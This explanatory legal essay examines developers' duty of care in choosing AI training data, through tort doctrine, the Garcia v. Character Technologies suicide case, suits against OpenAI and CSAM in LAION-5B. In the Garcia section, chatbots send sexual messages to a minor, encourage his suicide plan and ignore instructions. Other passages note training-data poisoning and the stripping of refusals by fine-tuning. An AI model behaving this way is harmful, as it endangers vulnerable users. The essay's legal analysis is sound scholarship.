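# A duty of care for choosing AI training data: what it would require

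## Negligence, defective products and how training data is chosen

An artificial intelligence model learns from training data, a collection (or corpus) of text, images or biological sequences. The model's developer, the organisation that trains it, decides what to collect, what to remove, how much weight to give each source and what to record about the data's origins. These decisions are called curation, and bad curation can hurt people. A corpus may contain instructions for making weapons, illegal images, or text planted to make the model misbehave. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to certain people. Drivers owe one to other road users, and surgeons to their patients. If developers owe one when they curate data, a person injured by a model could sue over the choice of data itself.

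Tort law lets injured people claim compensation in civil courts. In the United States, state judges have made most of it, and it differs somewhat from state to state. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Products liability, the law of defective goods, may also apply if courts treat AI models as products, which remains unsettled.

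### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that four things are each more likely than not: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and caused the plaintiff's injury through that breach, and the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages.

Duty is usually easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that everyone owes a general duty to avoid harming people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, or those people's property, with or without a contract. One exception bears on training data. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that a defendant generally has no duty to stop someone else from doing harm, unless the two have a special relationship, such as custody, or the defendant actively increased the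 danger. Much of the harm that people fear from badly chosen training data would come through someone else, such as a user who wants a weapon. A plaintiff would therefore argue that a developer who trains a model on weapons material has increased the danger and so owes a duty.

Most of the argument over curation would be about breach. The standard is objective, so a court compares the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same position, and ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. But the comparison takes account of skill. Choi suggests that a court might expect an AI modeller to know what someone with a doctorate in machine learning knows, while holding an analyst who cleans training data only to the standard of a high school or college graduate. If a junior analyst makes the decision that matters, the court might therefore judge it by the lower standard, although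 an employer shares liability for its employees' negligence at work.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" more exact comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was at a crowded Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted its lines badly, all six barges broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody told their crews it was leaking because the bargee, who should have been on board, had left the evening before. The barge sank, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner shared the blame.

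Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula, and judges have seldom done so since. They use it more to organize an argument than to calculate. Hand counted more than money as part of the burden, writing that a barge must not be "the bargee's prison". He held only that somebody should have been aboard during the working hours of daylight, and he left open what the owner's duty was at night.

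Taken literally, the formula demands too much, because few precautions abolish a risk. The relevant quantity is the part of the expected loss that the precaution removes:

B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁

Here P₀ and L₀ are the probability and the loss without the precaution, and P₁ and L₁ are the values with it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes optimal precautions as those "cost justified in terms of damages averted". The award in the barge case already followed this logic. A bargee on board could not have prevented the breakaway, since the tug's men would have ignored his protests, but he could have prevented the sinking. So the owner recovered all of the collision damage but bore a third of the sinking damage.

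Some invented figures show why the marginal reading matters for training data. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 billion, an expected loss of $10 million. A filter that costs $2 million and halves the chance reduces the expected loss by $5 million, so a developer who leaves it out is negligent. A second $2 million filter would lower the chance from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. That would reduce the expected loss by only $1 million, so a careful developer may skip it, even though the remaining expected loss of $5 million exceeds the filter's price. Real developers don't have such figures, so much of the dispute in an actual case would be over how likely the harm was and how much of it the omitted filter would have prevented.

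### Custom and statute

A developer in court will often answer that its competitors did the same. Hand (1932) dealt with that kind of answer in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey the next day and lost a barge each. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day. The master of another tow had put in at the breakwater after hearing the substance of the morning forecast, and three more tows had followed him. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard it, but the radios on both tugs were out of order. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised them.

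Only one line on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Hand still held the two tugs at fault, formally finding them unseaworthy. An adequate receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and provided warnings that a long, clumsy tow could get no other way. He conceded that a trade's common practice is usually what prudence requires, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that the courts make the final decision.

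The holding in *The T.J. Hooper* is a little narrower than its reputation suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which applies the case to AI, cites it for the rule that reasonable practice overrides common practice, and describes going without a radio as the common practice of the time. Judge Learned Hand did state that rule, but he found no custom on the facts, since some tugs had radios and others did not. He thought that where some people in a trade have judged a device necessary, a court may at least say that they were right. Much the same reasoning would apply to a screening step that only two or three AI developers have adopted.

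Choi does not think the reasonable modeller has to use cutting-edge research, especially where it is not well established in practice. The radio was also a recent device, but anybody could buy one. By that standard, a filter that one laboratory has already run on a full-sized corpus seems comparable to the radio, while a method that exists only in a conference paper probably is not.

Custom also counts for more against a defendant than in its favour. Van der Merwe and his co-authors report that courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, whereas a developer that followed them has persuasive evidence of care and no guarantee. (Physicians and lawyers are an exception, since custom does set their standard, and scholars dispute whether AI developers should join them.)

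Sometimes a legislature has already specified the precaution to take. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who breaks a safety statute has acted unreasonably, and the jury does not have to weigh the burden of the precaution against the risk. Traffic laws are the standard example. Courts differ over whether the violation is conclusive or only strong evidence. The statute must also be designed to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. Hand set aside a federal radio statute in the tug case for a similar reason, because it required ships to carry transmitters so that they could call for help, not so that they could receive news. A training data law intended to inform copyright owners, for instance, could likewise fail to help a plaintiff who suffered a physical injury. Obeying a statute is usually necessary to avoid liability but not sufficient.

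### Causation and the kinds of harm that count

Courts divide causation into two requirements. The first is factual, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. In a case over curation, the plaintiff would have to show that a model trained without the offending material would not have done the harm. Choi says this is difficult whenever a developer claims that further safety measures would have made no difference. A developer who left a dangerous document in a corpus might argue that many other documents contained the same information, or that the user could have found it in a library.

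The second requirement, proximate cause, excludes injuries that are too remote or too hard to foresee. A malicious user may break the chain of causation between developer and victim, but on the modern approach only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have themselves acknowledged the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it awkward for them to call it unforeseeable in court. They add that the outcome is far from certain, because some courts have held gun manufacturers not liable, on policy grounds, even for foreseeable shootings. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument if a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. That argument matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

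Finally, there must be an actual injury, so even reckless curation is not a tort if it hurts nobody. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, and so do the lost wages and medical bills that follow from them. Purely economic loss, such as lost profits without physical damage, often does not. Courts worry that such losses spread without limit and are hard to measure, and they prefer to leave them to contracts, where the parties can divide the risk in advance. A minority of courts allow recovery if they can limit it to an identifiable group, and courts make exceptions more readily for claims over professional malpractice and data breaches.

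Negligence law protects against economic and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, which leaves a wide gap for AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and another whose model foreseeably draws a child into sexualised conversation and causes severe distress. Under existing doctrine, neither developer would owe a duty. He proposes that courts extend the duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a tort or a crime if a person did it. Until they do, the strength of a claim depends a good deal on the type of harm. A person injured by a weapon has an ordinary claim, while a business that loses sales because planted text taught a model to recommend its competitor has a much weaker one.

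### Three kinds of product defect

Products liability offers a second route, which developed because consumers often struggled to prove negligence. A person whose cola bottle explodes can seldom discover what went wrong at the bottling plant. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law called restatements, endorsed strict liability in section 402A of its second restatement of torts. Under that rule, a seller is liable for harm caused by a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even after taking all possible care. Over the following decades, plaintiffs increasingly sued over products that factories had made exactly as planned, and the rule suited those cases less well. In 1998, the products liability volume of the institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced section 402A with three categories of defect. Judges may adopt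 restatements but are not bound by them.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A design defect is in the plan, so every unit has it. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings. Section 2(b) governs design defects and requires a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design, adopted by the seller or a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution, could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that its omission "renders the product not reasonably safe".

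Liability for a manufacturing defect is strict, and courts can manage a strict rule there because they can compare the product with the maker's own specification. In a design claim, the plaintiff attacks the specification itself, so the court has to imagine a different design and weigh the injuries it would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness. This risk-utility test is Hand's comparison applied to a product instead of a person's conduct. In *Wright v. Brooke Group Ltd*, a smoker's suit against cigarette makers, Ternus (2002) wrote for the Supreme Court of Iowa and called the distinction between strict liability and negligence in design cases "illusory". Her court adopted the three categories and stopped using either label for design claims.

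Whether a defect lies in a product's design or its manufacture can decide a case. A Texas jury awarded $215,380 to a man who blamed a manufacturing defect for the collapse of his new truck's rear axle assembly. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial in a 2007 decision reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The trial judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's specifications, so they might have faulted the design without proof that a safer one existed. The same confusion could arise with training data. Suppose that a developer's rules exclude certain files and some get in anyway. The corpus has departed from its specification, like the cracked bottle, yet every copy of the model has the flaw, as with a bad design. Ramakrishnan doubts that the manufacturing category fits the egregious flaws of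 foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers train on very broad data, and if he is right, the strict rule will seldom help plaintiffs.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the older rival to section 2(b), a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The cigarette companies in the Iowa case wanted this test, although it sounds friendlier to plaintiffs, because they argued that everybody knew smoking was dangerous. The court treated consumer expectations as one factor in the balance. California lets a plaintiff win a design claim under either test, following a 1978 decision that Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) discuss.

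Scholars disagree about which approach prevails. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend the requirement, which they helped to draft, as the majority position in American case law. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted it, though most now use some form of risk-utility test. The disagreement probably comes from whether one counts every court that weighs risks against benefits or only those that require the plaintiff to produce an alternative. The distinction matters a great deal for a plaintiff complaining about training data, because the alternative would be a model trained on a different corpus, and that model may not exist.

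Product liability law also covers less than negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, it would not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, from stolen models or from many free releases, because these involve no commercial sale or distribution. It also applies to the finished product rather than to procedures such as data curation.

### From web crawl to fine-tuning

A negligence claim needs a human decision to criticise, and a modern model involves fewer such decisions than conventional software, which programmers write line by line. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which begin more or less at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a learning algorithm feeds the model a fragment such as "The cat sat on a", compares its prediction with the word that came next, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over an enormous corpus. Nobody writes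 the resulting behaviour or can work it out by inspecting the weights. People do, however, choose the corpus, in stages.

The corpus usually starts with a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies. Some developers run their own crawlers. Many begin with the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies billions of pages and gives them away, or with a ready-made collection from a dataset publisher. Whoever operates the crawler decides which sites to visit, whether to respect owners' requests to stay out, and whether to store each page's address and date. The developer's acquisitions staff then decide whether to accept a collection without checking it. Without a record of provenance from this stage, nobody can later trace a harmful document to its source, and the developer will struggle to show a court what it checked.

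The next step is deduplication, because the web contains many copies of the same text. Engineers remove exact copies by comparing digital fingerprints of files, and they find near-copies by measuring how many short runs of words two documents share. They have to choose how much overlap makes a document a duplicate. Requiring too much leaves hundreds of versions of one passage in the corpus, which makes the model more likely to recite it word for word. If they require too little, they throw away documents that merely look alike.

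Developers address safety most directly when they filter the data. Crude rules remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are in unwanted languages or consist mostly of menus. Classifiers, which are small models that score each document, then look for low quality or for particular dangerous content. Managers and subject experts decide what counts as dangerous, and engineers choose the score at which a document is removed. In a corpus of a billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would leave 10,000 dangerous documents in place and remove about ten million harmless ones. The loss of those harmless documents is part of the burden of precaution, B in Hand's formula, along with the computing bill. An engineer can discover these errors with little effort by reading samples of what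 the filter removed and what it missed, but will not discover them by borrowing a blocklist and never checking the results.

The research team then sets the proportions of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers in the mix, often after trials on small models, and may repeat preferred sources several times during training. A small collection can therefore influence the model far more than its share of the raw data would suggest, so it deserves a closer check. Developers also add synthetic data, which is text that other models have generated. Ramakrishnan reports that synthetic data has played a large part in training some recent models, and that developers may be turning to it because they are running out of internet text. A team that generates synthetic data chooses the model that writes it and the instructions that model receives, and can pass that model's faults to the one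 being trained.

Before pretraining starts, a developer can remove a document by deleting a file. Afterwards, deleting the file does not change the weights, and the only sure way to undo the document's influence is to train again. The burden of the same precaution may therefore be trivial one month and enormous the next, so a plaintiff will want to know when the developer first learned of the problem.

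After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, annotators write or select examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use annotators' judgements to train a second model that scores the first model's answers, then train the first model to get higher scores. Developers use both methods to add skills and to teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons. They write the annotators' instructions and decide how much of the work to check, though the annotators may work for someone else. Choi warns that AI companies could classify the people who compile and clean large datasets as independent contractors, and so try to disclaim responsibility for their mistakes.

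Refusal training also affects how much care a developer owes when choosing pretraining data. If a model already declines most requests for dangerous help, filtering the pretraining corpus reduces only the risk that remains after the refusals, so under Hand's formula the developer has less reason to filter. The developer of an open-weight model has more reason to filter, because a stranger can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model on a small dataset. That person is also choosing training data, and is often the hardest party to find and sue.

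## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the claim that training data is a design defect

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Garcia's lawyers pleaded both negligence and product liability, and they blamed the model's training data as well as the app built around it.

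Garcia gave her account of the death in the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). In April 2023, Sewell began using Character.AI, an app where users talk with chatbots that play characters. Its store rating was then for ages 12 and over. He mostly chose characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and several of them exchanged sexual messages with him. He quit his school basketball team, slept badly and saw a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. Once, when he told the Daenerys character he had doubts about a plan to kill himself, it answered that this was no reason not to go through with it. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he was coming home. It urged him to "come home" as soon as possible, and he died that evening.

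### Garbage in, garbage out

Garcia's lawyers named their theory about the data after an old saying in computer science, "garbage in, garbage out". They alleged that AI companies train on datasets "widely known for toxic conversations, sexually explicit material, copyrighted data" and possibly child abuse images, and that Character Technologies had done the same. They had little evidence for this. Their footnote cites press articles about Books3, a collection of pirated books, about LAION, a set of images, and about how large technology companies gather data, none of them about the corpus behind Character.AI. But a plaintiff can rarely do much better before discovery, when the two sides must hand over documents, because most developers keep their training data secret.

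Character Technologies had described a "closed-loop strategy", in which it trained its own model, ran the chatbots on it and fed users' conversations back into training. From this, Garcia's lawyers made the more specific allegation that the company had trained the model on sexual conversations with children, including Sewell's, and so taught it to repeat them. This allegation concerns the company's own decision about data it had collected, so discovery could settle it. Leaving out the conversations of self-declared minors also looks like an easy precaution, because users gave a date of birth when they signed up.

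The lawyers also ran tests. A tester posing as a 13-year-old created a character called Beth Dutton and instructed it never to kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester within a few exchanges. The lawyers blamed sexual material in the training data. The tester then told a second character never to tell stories and a third never to swear, but each did so as soon as the tester asked. The lawyers blamed these two failures on the company's decision to make the model helpful and agreeable, which developers mostly do in fine-tuning. The tests are decent evidence that the model didn't follow its instructions, but they can't separate the effect of the pretraining corpus from that of later training.

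The design-defect claim also relies on the training data, but Garcia's lawyers did not propose better data. They listed seven reasonable alternative designs: admitting only adults, using the subscription fee as an age check, warnings, reporting tools, parental controls, protective default settings, and removing the features that made chatbots seem human. Directly after the passage on "garbage in, garbage out", they listed eight possible design changes, none of which is a different dataset. Elsewhere they asserted that clear guidelines for training data can "drastically reduce" toxic output, but they did not explain what the guidelines would contain.

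The plaintiffs also cite the training data in their failure-to-warn claim, as a danger that the company knew about and should have disclosed. This claim is easier for a plaintiff, who has to prove what the developer knew about its data but doesn't have to design a better corpus.

### The May 2025 order

Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss it. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would provide a remedy. On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed (*Order*, 2025).

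The company had argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose comments list a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but do not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected, for example, claims that a video game inspired a stabbing and claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books, but they have split over social media platforms. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim concerned defects in the app, not the information it delivered. Conway applied the same distinction and held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app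 "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The judge gave four examples of design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, it had no reporting tools, its characters had human mannerisms, and users could not exclude indecent content. Training data was not among them, and she did not decide whether a badly chosen corpus can be a defect. It is hard to say whether a corpus would count as design or expression. It consists of other people's words, so a complaint that it contains too much sexual text sounds like a complaint about expression. But choosing it is also an engineering decision that affects every copy of the model.

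Two of Conway's examples suggest that the choice of data belongs with design. If giving users no filter for indecent content is a design choice, then training the model on unfiltered text presumably is too. The other example is the chatbot's human mannerisms, such as saying "um". A chatbot acquires most of these from the dialogue in its training data, so a claim about mannerisms may already be a claim about data. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, and a higher court might well want a narrower rule.

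The defendants also made a second main argument, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation. Barrett thought that an algorithm is expressive if it carries out a person's decision to exclude a message, and she wondered whether the same is true when a platform's owners leave that decision to a language model. The free-speech group FIRE criticises Conway's analysis as cursory in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

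Barrett's distinction could weaken a claim about training data. The better a plaintiff proves that people at the company deliberately chose the texts, the more those people resemble the editors of an anthology, whose selection the First Amendment protects. The plaintiff could answer that, unlike an anthology, a training corpus is never shown to users. I expect courts would take that answer seriously, but no judge in *Garcia* had to consider it.

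Negligence doesn't depend on whether the app is a product. The company argued that it owed Sewell no duty, because the law rarely holds anyone responsible for the suicide of a person who is not in their custody, and Garcia conceded that the company did not have physical custody of him. Conway found a duty anyway. Florida law requires people to take care when their activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others that they are in a position to control, and she held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app. This reasoning extends to choosing training data more easily than the product ruling does, because nobody has more control than the developer over what a model learns from.

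### Google as a component supplier

Google had not distributed the app under its own name, so Garcia argued that it had supplied a component. A component maker is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product and the integration causes a defect that does the harm. Conway thought Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, since Google had made that technology public. But Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google and that the product could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. A Google spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* said that Google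 did not create, design or manage the app.

The same rules could apply to suppliers of data. A dataset publisher that posts a general web corpus publicly resembles a company that makes its technology public, and would probably escape liability unless the corpus itself was defective. A vendor that writes romantic dialogues commissioned by a chatbot company has a weaker defence, because it has helped to design the product. According to Garcia's complaint, Character Technologies had by October 2024 stopped training its own models from scratch and was fine-tuning open ones such as Meta's Llama. Someone who was injured by a version built on Llama and blamed the pretraining data would therefore have to sue Meta, which had offered the model to the general public.

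### The settlement

Garcia's allegations never went to trial. On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that she had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, who also settled four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not disclose the terms.

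Conway's order remains one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other courts need not follow it. It leaves open whether the app was defective, whether any defect caused the death, whether a chatbot's output is speech, and whether training data can be a defect at all. When the order came out, the law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

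### Describing a better corpus

If the case had gone to trial on the training data, Garcia would have needed to show a reasonable alternative design in a state that follows section 2(b). Florida's supreme court declined to require one in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), but she would still have had to prove causation by showing what a model trained on different data would have done.

An expert witness would have to describe an alternative corpus precisely enough for an engineer to build it, specifying which material to leave out, how to find it and how much harmless text to lose along with it. Sexual role-play is fairly easy to define. Suicide is harder, because a filter for it would also catch crisis-line guidance, clinical writing and many novels, and a model trained without these might respond worse to a suicidal user. Sewell's last conversation is the hardest to address, because lovers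 often beg the hero to come home in romantic fiction, and no sensible filter would remove such scenes. The claim that the training data was defective therefore fits the sexual messages much better than the final one.

The expert could then run an experiment. It would involve training a second model on the filtered corpus with everything else unchanged, giving both models Sewell's conversations up to each harmful reply, and having each model answer many times, since chatbots choose their words partly at random. If the original model gives a harmful reply with probability p₀ and the filtered model does so with probability p₁, the share of harmful replies that the filter would have prevented is roughly

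(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

If the filter had cut harmful replies from 4 per cent of the total to 1 per cent (the figures are invented), it would have prevented three-quarters of them. For any one harmful reply, that meets the civil standard of more likely than not. A cut to 3 per cent would have prevented only a quarter, which falls short of the standard. But Sewell used the app for ten months. Over 1,000 replies, even the better filter would have left about ten harmful ones instead of forty, and Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that he would have survived if he had received only those ten.

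The experiment would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively. Garcia's lawyers cited a 2023 interview with Shazeer whose title puts the cost of training a single model at $2 million. An expert could save money by using smaller models, although the company would object that they were not its product. Obtaining the original corpus might be harder. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had reviewed her son's last messages but that she could not see them, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. The company would presumably have defended its corpus at least as firmly, and a court would probably have let only lawyers and experts see it.

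An age limit requires no such proof. If the app had kept out 14-year-olds, Sewell would not have been talking to it. A filter on the chatbot's output is also easier to test, because an expert can add one to the existing model. Character.AI had such a filter by August 2024, and it interrupted one of the testers' sessions eight times, though much sexual material still got through. These differences probably explain why lawyers who complained about data asked for age limits and warnings. Like refusal training, these cheaper measures reduce the value of better data under Hand's formula.

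### Later suits against OpenAI

The best-known later case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Technology that a company has already built is a much stronger alternative design than a hypothetical training corpus.

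OpenAI disputed causation, arguing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A plaintiff who blamed the training data would face the same defence, and would also have to prove what a model trained on different data would have written.

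McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs blame the death of a 23-year-old on ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. An upgrade at least allows a real comparison, since an expert can test the older version, but successive models differ in much besides their training data.

Early in 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated about a dozen suits against OpenAI, including Raine's. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions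 Against OpenAI* (2026). Training data may have contributed to all of this behaviour, but the plaintiffs can complain about it without tracing its source.

In a related federal case over a killing, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the California proceedings. He reasoned in part that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, as Daily Journal reports in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. This distinction also matters for training data, because a developer who knows that its corpus is full of sexual text does not necessarily know that the model will encourage violence.

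On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the suits and many similarities to the states' earlier claims against Meta. Consumer protection law often lets a state sue over a misleading statement without proving that it injured a particular person. An attorney general could therefore challenge a company's public statements about filtering its data and avoid most of the problems of proof that Garcia would have faced.

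In their rulings, Conway, Murphy and Seeborg did not decide whether a choice of training data can be a defect. Conway ruled on features of the app, and the other two ruled on how and where the cases should proceed. A suit alleging that xAI trained its Grok model on child abuse images concerns the dataset more directly.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Garcia asked the senators to protect state product liability law. Later that month, the subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, and its senior Democrat, Dick Durbin, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

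The Act would settle the argument over products and services, as the European Union has done by including software in its product liability law. But the Act's test for a design defect, like section 2(b), requires a reasonable alternative design. A plaintiff who blamed the training data would still have to describe a better corpus and prove what a model trained on it would have done.

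## Child abuse images in LAION-5B and other training data

If a training corpus contains photographs of children being sexually abused, a plaintiff would have little trouble describing a better one, since the same corpus without those photographs would be better. Such pictures, often called child sexual abuse material or CSAM, are illegal to possess in most countries, and no developer has a reason to keep them. Child protection organisations hold lists that identify millions of them, so a developer can check for them by machine. The best-documented failure to check concerns LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion captioned pictures that LAION, a German non-profit, assembled from the archives of Common Crawl.

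Each entry in LAION-5B holds a picture's web address, a caption and a few machine-made scores, but not the picture itself. One of the scores estimates how likely the picture is to be "not safe for work". To train a model on the dataset, developers run a program that downloads the pictures from those addresses. Stability AI helped to fund the dataset, and parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image generators.

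### The Stanford study

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began examining the dataset in September 2023, after Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told him about a Spanish caption that seemed to describe abuse. American law did not allow Thiel to look at such pictures, so he relied mainly on hash matching. A computer reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash summarises the picture's visual pattern, so a resized or lightly edited copy gets a similar hash. Whoever runs the scan decides how similar two hashes must be to count as a match.

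Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both kinds of hash, a similarity search and a classifier. He explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual matching service. The service fetched the pictures, so Stanford never downloaded them. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches and discarded the errors.

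Thiel used the confirmed matches to find more. The dataset came with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what each picture shows, and he searched for entries with embeddings similar to those of the confirmed images. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. Lists of known abuse images don't include pictures that nobody has reported, so he also ran unmatched pictures through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre. Finally, he compared the exact hashes in the dataset's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse images in the United States.

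Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside reviewers validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The validated images make up about one in every 5.8 million entries. Thiel called the total a significant undercount. The industry's hash lists are incomplete, the classifier he used to select his starting sample makes mistakes, he had no access to LAION's original copies of the pictures, and about 30 per cent of the addresses he checked no longer worked. He told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times higher, but called this a gut feeling.

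Thiel was more cautious about how the images had affected the models. An image generator that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so the abuse images may have added little to its general ability. He thought they probably still had some influence, especially where the dataset contained many copies of one picture, since repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim. Garcia's expert would have needed to train a second model on a cleaned corpus and compare the two. That experiment might therefore show almost no difference in general, but a noticeable one for a few people whose pictures recur.

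### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally tell the affected organisation first, so that it can act before the public learns of the flaw.

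Thousands of people already had copies of the dataset, so if LAION deleted a few thousand entries and published the rest, anyone with a copy could compare the two versions and obtain a list of addresses of abuse images. Thiel had come to think that the dataset needed a much more drastic revision or should disappear.

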